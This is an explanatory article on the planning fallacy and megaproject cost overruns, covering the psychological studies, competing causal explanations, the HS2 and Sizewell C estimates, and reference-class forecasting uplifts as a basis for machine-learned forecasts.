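# Can machine-learned forecasts correct the planning fallacy in megaprojects?

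## What is the planning fallacy, and how far do megaprojects overrun?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plan will take, how much it will cost or what could go wrong with it, despite knowing that similar plans have overrun. Psychologists first described it in ordinary work such as writing papers and repairing power stations. It is now one of the standard explanations for overruns in megaprojects, which are projects that cost about one billion US dollars or more, such as railways, dams, nuclear plants, Olympic Games and very large computer systems. Most megaprojects cost more than their planners forecast, and many open years late.

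Governments and investors base decisions on these forecasts. Since the early 2000s, some governments have corrected planners' estimates with statistics from completed projects. More recently, researchers have fitted machine-learning models to project records, hoping to improve on both the planners' estimates and the simple statistical corrections.

### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency that was published as a paper in 1979. They distinguish two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, and distributional information describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the usual sales of novels are distributional. People, including planners, rely heavily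 on singular information even when they have little of it.

Forecasting from the details of the plan is now known as the inside view. The planner estimates each part and adds up the results. This goes wrong partly because people are bad at judging intuitively how likely it is that at least one of many possible mishaps will happen. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but with twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky add that padding the estimate seldom cures the error, because the padded figure stays too close to the original.

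A forecaster taking the outside view asks how long similar projects usually take and places the new one among them, instead of listing possible mishaps. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) retells how Kahneman encountered this contrast on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. One of these estimates came from the team's curriculum expert, who gave a realistic forecast only when someone asked how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

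Familiarity makes this worse, because people who know a project in detail, or care about it intensely, see what is unique in it and lose sight of the class it belongs to. The wording of the question also matters. People think of a new product's components when asked what it will cost, but may think of earlier budgets when asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget.

A British dispute from October 2026 over Sizewell C, a nuclear power station with an estimated construction cost of £40.5–47.7 billion, illustrates both views. The responsible ministry argues that copying the reactor design of an earlier station, Hinkley Point C, and applying the lessons learned there will reduce the risk. The Public Accounts Committee, the members of Parliament who examine public spending, counters in *Sizewell C* (2026) that nobody anywhere has finished a comparable station on time and on budget, and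 that projects with this reactor design have run up to 14 years late. The ministry could still be right that a repeat build will do better than comparable projects, but the outcome won't be known for years, since the station is expected to be fully operational in 2039.

### What outsiders see

There was little experimental work on the fallacy before Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported five studies of it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the best known, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the students submitted their theses.

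| Assumption | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Even the worst-case date was, on average, a week too early. The average delay would be larger if it included four students who had still not submitted two semesters after the call. But the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who named a later date tended to finish later. Badly biased forecasts can still put projects in roughly the right order, and a statistical correction can use that ranking.

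To test whether the students were merely trying to look good, the researchers told some participants in a second study that they would check the predictions against the outcomes. Those participants were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students felt 74 per cent certain of meeting their predicted dates for academic tasks, but only 37 per cent met them. In a third study, participants spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting. Plans for the task made up 71 per cent of those thoughts, possible future problems 3 per cent and past problems 1 per cent. *Backward planning*, a study of ways to make time predictions more realistic, briefly lists later research that found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

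The study most relevant to machine forecasting asked people to predict when someone else would finish a task. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers a description of a student's computer assignment, its deadline, and the student's own prediction. Some observers also read the student's plans, some read how long the student had taken on similar work, and some read both. On average, the students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5.

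The optimism disappeared when people predicted how long somebody else's task would take. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their forecasts, compared with one in forty of the students themselves. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible obstacles. A detached forecaster, whether human or machine, is appealing because it has no plan of its own to focus on and no past delays to excuse.

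The observers' detachment did not make them more accurate, however. On average, they overestimated completion times by 1.7 days, while the students underestimated them by 1.3. The observers' typical error was also larger (2.7 days against 1.8), though the sample was too small to establish that difference. When the researchers had students connect their past experience to the task, the optimistic bias disappeared, but the students' predictions were still off by about as much as before, now too long as often as too short. Removing bias does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate, so a method for megaprojects should be tested for both bias and accuracy.

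Unlike a student planning a thesis, a ministry planning a railway has professional estimators, reviewers and years to prepare, but it also has reasons to want a low estimate. Researchers still dispute how much of the underestimation in megaproject forecasts comes from honest optimism, deliberate understatement or plain error. They agree more readily that it exists, though measuring it takes some care.

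### Overrun depends on the baseline

An overrun is the actual cost or duration divided by a stated earlier estimate, minus one, so its size depends on which estimate is used. Suppose a sponsor (the body or person who wants a project approved and supplies or commissions its estimate) announces a bridge at 1.0 billion, signs contracts at 1.3 billion and eventually pays 1.5 billion. The overrun is 50 per cent measured from the announced figure, but about 15 per cent measured from the contracts.

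Both figures are correct, but one measures how well the people who approved the bridge knew its price, and the other measures how closely the builders kept to their contracts. The choice of starting estimate also affects comparisons of forecasting methods. Forecasting from contract sums is easier because much of the cost growth has already happened by then, so a small error at that stage doesn't prove that a method would be accurate when the project could still be rejected.

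Cost estimates can also be hard to compare because they use different price years. In 2020 the Department for Transport, the sponsor of High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, put its cost at £35–45 billion in 2019 prices. In May 2026 the department raised this to £87.7–102.7 billion. According to *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the new range counts past spending at the prices paid at the time and future work at 2025 prices, with no allowance for later inflation. In 2019 prices it comes to £70.9–82.2 billion. The railway is unfinished, so the overruns below compare one forecast with another.

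| 2020 estimate (2019 prices) | 2026 estimate | Implied overrun |
|---|---|---|
| £35bn (low end) | £70.9bn, in 2019 prices | 103% |
| £45bn (high end) | £82.2bn, in 2019 prices | 83% |
| £35bn (low end) | £87.7bn, in mixed prices | 151% |
| £45bn (high end) | £102.7bn, in mixed prices | 128% |

The two lower rows include general inflation in the overrun. Their figures are accurate, but the upper two rows are the fair comparison.

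The schedule has also slipped. In 2020 the department expected the full line to open between 2031 and 2036, and it now expects an opening between May 2040 and December 2043. In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, the transport secretary, Alexander (2026), concedes that spending is already close to the original budget and that about as many years of work remain as when construction started in 2020. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), the notice of a hearing on 14 September, still gave a cost of up to £102.7 billion and completion in 2040–43.

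An accurate forecast might have changed the decision. The department now calculates that if it had known the current costs in 2020, it would have estimated the line's benefits at 0.3 to 0.4 times its costs, which is poor value for money on the department's own scale.

Rebaselining, which means replacing a project's original budget or schedule part-way through, also moves the baseline. Managers need to do it because they can't run a project against a budget that everyone knows is no longer realistic. HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line, plans to complete a new detailed cost and schedule baseline by spring 2027. If the line then opens exactly on the new figures, a record that begins in 2027 will show no overrun. Anyone who collects project data for a forecasting model therefore has to find out which budget each record refers to.

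### Average overruns and the fat tail

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review from Cranfield University, compiles average cost overruns from earlier research. Olympic Games overran by 157 per cent on average, dams by 96, information technology projects by 73 and rail projects by 40. Across 25 types of project, the averages range from 1 to 238 per cent. Schedules also overran, by 45 per cent for dams, 74 for hydroelectric power and 23 for transport.

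These figures are rough guides because they come from separate studies, which may not have used the same baseline, and some of the projects cost less than a billion dollars. Much of the data also comes from Flyvbjerg and co-authors, so the figures are less independent than they appear. Estimates also vary between samples of the same project type. Flyvbjerg earlier reported cost overruns of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads, all after removing inflation.

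As a crude correction, adding the 40 per cent average overrun for rail to the 2020 estimate for HS2 gives £49–63 billion in 2019 prices. That is much closer to the current range than the original estimate was, but still about £20 billion too low.

Averages often fall short in this way because overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail. Nobody is three times as tall as the average person, and adding one person to a crowd hardly changes its mean height. A project cannot come in more than 100 per cent under budget, but there is no limit to how far it can go over.

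Buehler and colleagues write that many people consider the Sydney Opera House the champion of planning disasters. The 1957 estimate was $7 million, with completion in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, an overrun of 1,357 per cent. If the opera house were grouped with ninety-nine projects that finished exactly on budget, the mean overrun of the hundred would be about 14 per cent, which is not close to the overrun of any of them. A sponsor who added 14 per cent to every budget would set aside too much for ninety-nine projects and far too little for the opera house. A researcher who drew ten of the hundred at random would miss the opera house nine times in ten, and would then conclude that such projects do not overrun.

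Real distributions are less extreme but skewed in the same direction. Flyvbjerg found that errors in transport forecasts consistently depart from a symmetrical bell curve and average well away from zero. Many of the student theses were submitted within five or ten days of the predicted date, with a long tail of late ones and almost none markedly early. A skewed distribution need not have a fat tail, so neither finding settles how extreme the worst megaprojects can be, but both are reason enough to ask for the full spread of past outcomes as well as the mean. A model trained on a few hundred projects has the same problem as the researcher with a sample of ten, because its records may contain very few of the disasters that a sponsor would most like to foresee.

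### Planners, reference classes and learned models

Three kinds of forecaster can supply the estimate. Planners are the engineers, cost estimators and managers who know the project, and they forecast mostly from its own details. For the 2026 estimate of HS2, HS2 Ltd's staff divided the programme into 21 projects, reviewed the scope, schedule, cost and risk of each, added them together and tested the total against a set of scenarios. Internal and outside experts scrutinised the estimates during this work. The base estimate is the planners' figure before any statistical correction.

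A reference class is a set of similar, completed projects. To apply the outside view, the forecaster looks up how far each project overran its estimate and uses the spread of those overruns to decide how much to add to the new project's base estimate. This addition is called an uplift. The method is simple, but it gives a railway through open fields the same percentage uplift as a railway under a city if both are in the same class. The forecaster can split the class to separate them, but each part will then contain fewer cases.

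A learned model is a statistical rule that a computer fits to the records of past projects. Each record pairs facts known at an early date, such as the project's type, size, location and base estimate, with its final cost or duration. Given the same kinds of facts about a new project, the model returns a learned forecast. Like the outside view, this forecast relies on past outcomes, but it can also draw on many features at once and so account for some of the detail a planner would consider.

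Kahneman and Tversky advised that a forecast should lie between the average for similar cases and the forecaster's impression of the particular case, and closer to the average when outcomes are less predictable. A human analyst has to judge how much weight the details of the case deserve, while a learned model estimates that weight from the data. This is an advantage if the records are plentiful and truthful, but planners and sponsors wrote most of them.

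## Why do megaproject forecasts come out too low?

Researchers offer four main explanations. Planners may sincerely believe estimates that are too optimistic. Sponsors may deliberately lower their estimates to win approval. Governments may tend to choose the projects whose estimates happen to be too low. Projects may also change after approval and run into difficulties that nobody could have priced at the start. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same project. The mix matters because a correction based on past overruns would work better against some causes than others.

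### Honest optimism

Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect better outcomes than experience warrants. If it is the main cause, professional planners are making the same mistake as the students who predicted when they would finish their theses. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a second mechanism, anchoring. People who have just seen a number keep their own estimate too close to it, even when they know the number is arbitrary. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. A detailed project plan is a far more persuasive anchor than an arbitrary number, which helps to explain why padding an estimate seldom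 raises it enough.

The best field evidence in the same article comes from a study of 44 pioneering chemical plants by the Rand Corporation, a US research institute. The plants' owners included 3M, DuPont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and managers were still underestimating the final cost at every later stage. A year after start-up, about half of the plants produced less than 75 per cent of their intended output. Deceit is less likely here because the companies were spending their own money, although a plant's champions would still have needed head office to approve it.

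Optimism should fade where people get quick, frequent and clear feedback. Weather forecasters get it constantly, and their forecasts are close to unbiased. A large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, so a planner may see only a handful of outcomes in a career.

### Deliberate understatement

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately biasing a forecast to influence a decision. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, made the best-known case that it is the main cause of overruns. They compared the final construction costs of 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates when the decision to build was made, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects, and the average overrun was 28 per cent.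 The average project cost about $349 million, so most were smaller than megaprojects.

The three researchers then worked by elimination. If the cause were honest error, they argued, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would improve as methods and data improved. A statistical test ruled out an even split, and the overruns showed no clear trend over 70 years. Optimism also seemed implausible to them, because a whole profession of forecasters would have had to fool themselves for decades without learning. That left economic and political motives. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but said they had not conclusively proved it.

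This argument by elimination is weaker than it looks. The researchers knew the year of decision for only 111 projects, and overruns varied so much that a sample this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. A test using the year of completion covered 246 projects and has the same problem to a lesser degree. Planners might also fail to improve because they rarely see how their forecasts turned out, not because they intend to deceive. The claim about the even split has a more serious flaw, which becomes clear from the third explanation.

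Interviews give more direct evidence. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport projects in the United States. In case after case, they told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger estimates for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial, and the sample was small. Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi later heard similar accounts in Britain, where one interviewee told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The interviews show that some sponsors and planners deliberately distort forecasts, but they can't show how much of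 a 28 per cent average overrun comes from this.

Economists would expect some deliberate bias in these forecasts because of the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and wants something different. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a chain of these relationships for a city tunnel. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend their money well, and the state government relies on the city for figures about the tunnel. But the city is competing with other cities for the same funds, so it gains from forecasting a low cost and a high benefit. The city in turn relies on consultants, who want to work on the next stage of the project, and on contractors, who can bid low if they expect to renegotiate later. Elections are held about every four years, well before most such projects open, so the people who published the estimate have often moved on by the time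 the costs are due. The number of people involved also makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

If incentives are the cause, forecasts should be worst where sponsors compete hardest for money. Rail projects often compete for discretionary grants, while road agencies tend to receive a block of money to divide among their own projects. Rail overruns are about twice as large as road overruns. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts in 25 per cent of the rail projects and in none of the road projects. But honest optimism would produce a similar gap, because road projects are more common and their planners have more chances to learn.

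The Sydney Opera House shows how deliberate understatement and forecasting error can combine in a single overrun figure. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, published a low budget and had construction started before an election so that no successor could stop it. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If he was right, the real estimate was about $56 million, and the overrun was about 82 per cent of that estimate, compared with 1,357 per cent of the published budget. Utzon had his father's reputation to defend, so it is uncertain how much of the overrun came from understatement and how much from error, but an analyst with only the published budget and the final cost could not separate the two.

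### Choosing the estimates that are too low

The average project can overrun even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government is comparing ten ways to cross a river. Each would cost 100, but nobody knows this. The estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve and average zero, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 80 and 120. The government picks the option with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, at 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69. The crossing still costs 100, an overrun of roughly 45 per cent.

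The other nine estimates average a little over 103, so the ten are correct on average. But only the chosen project is built, so only its large error enters the records. The chosen estimate will be too low unless all ten exceed 100, which happens once in 1,024 times. With only three options, the chosen one still overruns seven times in eight, or 87.5 per cent of the time, close to the 86 per cent in the 2002 study. Its estimate averages about 83, which gives an overrun of about 20 per cent.

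Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that under very general conditions, selecting projects partly by their forecasts makes the forecasts of approved projects too optimistic on average. Call a project's true payoff X and its forecast payoff Y, and suppose the forecasts are unbiased, so that Y − X averages zero across all candidates. If a higher forecast makes approval more likely, Y − X must average above zero among the approved projects, even if other factors also influence the decision. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

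One study estimated how large the effect of selecting projects by their forecasts might be, using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. It treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create artificial forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects' costs overran by about 15 per cent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and by about 30 per cent when it was 50 per cent. An earlier review of 21 studies found average overruns of 0 to 50 per cent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the size that researchers observe.

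That example only shows what could happen. In practice, the size of the effect depends on how many candidates the government rejects and how much their true costs differ, both of which are hard to observe. Rejecting more candidates produces larger overruns. If the true costs of the ten river crossings also varied, with a standard deviation of 20, the cheapest estimate would average about 56 and the chosen crossing would actually cost about 78. The overrun would fall to about 39 per cent, and the government would still have done better than by choosing at random.

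A critic might object that politicians often ignore the estimates, and some studies have found little link between benefit–cost ratios and approval. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that cost nearly always has some influence because money is scarce, and that even a project with no obvious rival has survived earlier rounds in which officials dropped other ideas. They do not deny that sponsors deceive, but they argue that an average overrun, however large or statistically significant, cannot prove deception. This removes the main step in the 2002 argument.

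### Changing projects and honest error

Other researchers, including Peter Love, Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto, put more weight on how projects change after the early estimate. That estimate describes a rough design on ground that nobody has yet surveyed. In the following years, engineers learn what the soil is like, safety rules change, and towns along the route ask for tunnels and stations, so the final cost is for a different project from the one estimated.

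*Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) describes a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns. Costs rose by about 350 per cent on average before construction and by about 45 per cent during it. In one case, a plan to upgrade an old ski jump grew into two new hills and a large arena. But the study also contains evidence of shading. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the changes needed to the surrounding roads. These became a separate project that eventually cost more than the opera house.

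*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) covers a larger and less extreme sample, the projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Between a project's first appearance in a plan and its being ready for construction, its estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent on average. The increase was 20 per cent or less for half of the projects, so a minority with very large increases accounts for much of the average. But for 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost averaged only 4 per cent above the estimate at the formal go-ahead.

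Late estimates this accurate make poor costing methods, or optimism that lasts until building starts, unlikely explanations, at least in Sweden. New information and redesign should sometimes make a project cheaper, yet cost increases were much more common than decreases. Eliasson attributes this to lock-in. Swedish projects must pass three decision points, and the government could cancel them at any of these but rarely does, so the first decision, made on the vaguest estimate, usually settles whether a project goes ahead. Once everyone expects it to go ahead, its managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design, and a municipality whose cooperation they need can demand expensive additions. The beneficiaries of each addition lobby for it, but nobody lobbies for the project elsewhere that will lose the money, because it hasn't been identified.

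Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration has much reason to understate the costs of the projects it plans and builds, because its total budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Eliasson also holds a post at the agency, so this is an insider's judgement. Local promoters do have a reason to understate costs, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

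Much of the other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Andalib and Mills reviewed 108 studies of overruns in depth and found that 61 per cent relied on questionnaires or interviews in which participants rated the importance of possible causes. An engineer who worked on a tunnel that flooded will remember the flood, but may not know, or may not want to say, that the original budget had no allowance for one.

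### The dispute between Love and Flyvbjerg

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study. They argued that the choice between error and lying was a false one that did not fit how public bodies procure large projects. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, preferring the budget at the time of contracting, and denied that the 258 projects were a representative sample. On the causes, they wrote, "No evidence at all supports the causal claims of delusion and deception."

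Flyvbjerg, Ansar and 12 co-authors replied in the same journal with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They defended their baseline as the right one for judging the decision to build. They agreed that the sample was probably unrepresentative, as the original study had acknowledged, but argued that this bias made overruns look too small, because managers of badly run projects are less willing to release their figures. They also rejected the studies that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had offered for comparison. Five of these covered American highway work that cost an average of roughly one to five million dollars. A sixth, from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, relied mainly on a database from which the researchers had removed 56 of the most extreme overruns.

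Flyvbjerg's side has the better case on how often overruns occur. Love's earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects found overruns in 55 of them, even though it measured from the later baseline, which makes overruns look smaller.

The reply is less convincing about causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues distinguish causes from root causes. They accept that bad weather, difficult geology and changes of scope raise costs, but argue that the root cause is planners' failure to allow for things they know from experience can happen. This is a fair point about foreseeable risks, which the outside view is meant to capture. But as an explanation of overruns, it comes close to counting every omission as bias, and then no overrun could be evidence against it. The reply also repeats the claim that honest errors would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, although Eliasson and Fosgerau had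 shown five years earlier that this need not be so.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui returned to the subject a year later in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019). They argued that the support for the planning fallacy rests on artefacts of method, and blamed its popularity on a "compulsion to theorize".

Since then, some of the critics have moved towards a joint explanation. Ika, Pinto and Love (2022), in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, consider the fallacy alongside the Hiding Hand, the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who underestimate a project's difficulties may also underestimate their ability to solve them. *Bias versus error*, which draws on a veterans' hospital in Colorado and the Philharmonie concert hall in Paris, treats bias and error as working together. Flyvbjerg's side had partly anticipated this in 2009 by describing delusion and deception as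 complementary. Eliasson offers a more specific combination of the two camps' explanations, in which complexity makes early estimates uncertain, and political and psychological pressures then stop anyone from reconsidering a project when its cost turns out to be high.

### Can overrun data tell the causes apart?

The main patterns in the records of past overruns fit all four explanations.

| Pattern | Optimism | Misrepresentation | Selection | Change and error |
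|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most projects overrun | Planners expect too few problems | Sponsors want approval | Low estimates win | Additions outnumber cuts |
| No clear improvement over decades | Planners see few outcomes | The incentives remain | Early estimates remain uncertain | Projects still grow after approval |
| Rail overruns more than roads | Rail planners get less practice | Rail sponsors compete harder for grants | Rail estimates may be less certain | Rail may be more complex |
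| Most growth comes before construction | Early plans are the least tested | Sponsors need approval early | The choice rests on early estimates | The design is still changing |

Flyvbjerg's explanation for low forecasts changed between 2002 and 2018, even though later datasets confirmed the original results. In 2002, he and two co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause. By 2018, he and a larger group named psychological and political bias together as the root cause.

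Eliasson and Fosgerau show that if forecast errors add to the true payoff, selection makes the forecasts most inflated for the completed projects that turned out worst. This pattern would not appear if planners inflated every forecast by the same amount and nobody selected on the result. Finding it would therefore be evidence of selection, but it wouldn't rule out optimism or lying as well. A more direct test would be to take projects that governments rejected and estimate their costs again with the same care as the approved ones. If the original estimates for the rejected projects were about right or too high, selection would explain a good part of the overruns. If they were also far too low, something other than selection must have made them too low before governments chose.

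Reforms provide only limited evidence about why forecasts are too low. Eliasson cites research finding that external checks on early estimates sharply reduced overruns in Norway. That improvement doesn't identify the cause, because an outside reviewer can catch low estimates whether they result from optimism, misrepresentation or carelessness, and more accurate estimates also reduce the overruns that come from selection. Eliasson suspects that optimism, misrepresentation and selection may be impossible to separate.

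### What a statistical correction could fix

Honest optimism is the easiest cause of low forecasts to correct. If railway planners' forecasts are regularly 30 per cent too low, and they keep planning in the same way, adding the right percentage makes the forecasts correct on average. This would not help in choosing between two railways unless the correction also accounted for which railway's planners were more optimistic.

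When sponsors misrepresent their forecasts, adding the same percentage can correct for past understatement, but it works only while sponsors don't react to it, because they still have a motive to understate. A sponsor who expects a reviewer to add 40 per cent can submit 71 instead of 100, and the corrected figure will be back at about 100.

When selection makes forecasts too low, a uniform correction fixes the budget but does not change which project is chosen. In the river example, adding about 45 per cent to the winning estimate of 69 brings it to the true cost of 100. Adding it to all ten estimates keeps them in the same order, so the government picks the same crossing. It also raises the nine rejected estimates to about 150 on average, though those crossings would have cost 100, because the correction is based only on projects that were built. Requiring a more favourable forecast for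 approval does not solve the problem either. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a stricter threshold increases the average disappointment, even though the approved projects are better.

More accurate estimates of the individual options would improve both the budget and the choice. If better information halved the standard deviation of the errors in the river example from 20 to 10, the lowest estimate would average about 85 and the overrun would fall to about 18 per cent. Where the options truly differ, the government would also choose the best one more often. A learned model could in principle improve these estimates more than applying a single percentage to each type of project, provided that the facts known early distinguish the expensive options from the cheap ones.

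Scope change limits that accuracy. A forecaster can use past projects to estimate how much railways tend to grow after approval and add that amount, but can't use them to predict that a particular ski jump will become an arena, because nobody has decided that yet. The extra money can also encourage the growth it was meant to cover. Eliasson found that managers tend to treat the first estimate as a sum to design up to and have little reason to economise while they stay below it. A larger estimate would give them more room to expand the design.

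## How does reference-class forecasting correct an estimate, and has it worked?

Reference-class forecasting (RCF) turns the outside view into a set procedure for choosing an uplift. It assumes only that the new estimate is too low by about as much as past estimates were, and for much the same mix of reasons. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to decide whether past overruns came from optimism, deceit, selection or changing plans.

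### From past overruns to a new budget

Flyvbjerg describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar, completed projects, works out how far each one overran its estimate, and reads off the overrun that a chosen share of them did not exceed. That overrun becomes the uplift:

corrected budget = base estimate × (1 + Q(p))

p is the funder's desired chance of staying within budget, and Q(p) is the smallest overrun that at least a share p of past projects stayed at or below. Suppose ten past projects overran by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 150 per cent. Five of them overran by 20 per cent or less, so the P50 uplift is 20 per cent. Eight overran by 50 per cent or less, so the P80 uplift is 50 per cent.

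The best-known real uplifts are the ones Flyvbjerg published for rail in 2006 and again in 2008. For a railway with a base estimate of £1 billion, they give these budgets:

| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift | Corrected budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (P50) | 40% | £1.40bn |
| 20% (P80) | 57% | £1.57bn |
| 10% (P90) | 68% | £1.68bn |

Going from P50 to P90 adds £280 million. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many funders would accept an increase from £1 billion to £1.68 billion after the planners had supposedly finished their estimate. They ask whether a compromise increase of 20 or 30 per cent might be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to invite additions to the design.

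Flyvbjerg recommends P50 only for funders who accept a high risk, or who pay for many projects at once and can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. A funder with a single project and no spare money should choose P80 or P90. Even a funder with a large portfolio should expect to overrun at P50, because P50 is the median overrun and a few very bad projects raise the mean above the median. The P50 uplift for roads is 15 per cent, but the average road in Flyvbjerg's research overran by 20.4 per cent. A ministry that funded a hundred roads of equal size at P50 should therefore expect to spend about 4.7 per cent more than its total budget (1.204 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.047).

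The higher percentiles rest on very few projects. The British rail class contained 46 projects, so fewer than five lie beyond the P90 uplift. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) compared this class with a larger and more recent set of rail projects and found a higher P80 and a lower P40. Of 63 light-rail projects, 6 per cent overran by at least 143 per cent. HS2 also looks like a project from the tail, because adding 68 per cent to its 2020 estimate of £35–45 billion gives £59–76 billion, and both ends of that range are below those of the current forecast of £71–82 billion in the same prices.

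The formula also requires the past overruns to be measured from the same kind of figure as the new estimate. Suppose the budgets in the class already included a 10 per cent contingency, which is a reserve for unforeseen costs, and the new base estimate includes none. A 40 per cent uplift then gives a budget of 1.40 times the base estimate, when the budget needed is 1.54 times (1.1 × 1.4). The opposite mistake, which is to apply an uplift based on budgets without contingency to an estimate that includes it, counts the same risks twice. Love and other critics have called RCF a "contingency on a contingency".

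Flyvbjerg and Budzier found a mismatch of this kind in the British guidance for rail. The overruns behind the 40 per cent uplift were measured from the final decision to build, but the guidance applied that uplift to estimates from an earlier stage, when planners were still choosing between options. For the final business case, it set an uplift of only 6 per cent on top of the planners' own average allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider this too low and unsupported by the data.

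### Choosing the class

A planner could compare a new metro with all transport projects, all railways, or only metros in tunnels. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) studied this choice by interviewing 76 project managers and analysing 52 projects. Cantarelli and colleagues report that matching projects on more properties made RCF more accurate but less reliable, because each class contained fewer cases. Splitting 52 projects by three yes-or-no properties produces eight classes averaging six or seven projects each. The P80 uplift in such a small class is its second-worst overrun, so one more large overrun would change it.

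Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that 20 to 30 projects are enough to start with, and that forecasters should use statistical tests to decide which project types to group together. They found light rail statistically similar to other rail, so they think limiting the class to light rail would discard useful information. Grouping types that test as similar is a reasonable default, though a test on a few dozen projects can easily miss a real difference.

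The location and date of the reference projects also matter. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, compared 25 Hong Kong roads with 863 roads in 34 countries. Costs overran by an average of 11 per cent in Hong Kong and 20 per cent in the international group, measured from the decision to build. This difference was not statistically significant, but overruns were clearly less frequent in Hong Kong, occurring in seven projects in ten compared with nine in ten internationally. The international group served as a benchmark, so the comparison does not test whether RCF works. It suggests that a Hong Kong planner who used the international record might have added too much to an estimate. The researchers also excluded projects that started before 1993 from their reference class, because Hong Kong introduced a new way of estimating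 risk at that time and its forecasts improved.

Some researchers keep every project and give more weight to the most similar ones, which avoids choosing between a broad and a narrow class. Suppose five railways overran by 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 per cent. With equal weights, the P50 uplift is 40 per cent. If the last two ran under cities, as the new one will, and each counts three times as much as the others, the P50 uplift rises to 60 per cent. In the similarity-based forecasting of Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), experts judge how similar each project is, while Zani, Adey and Carroll (2024) derive the weights from data. Both teams report better forecasts than the methods they compared against, but the first relied on an experiment and the second on a simulated application. Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution until there are wider tests. A learned model extends this idea by estimating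 from the records which similarities matter.

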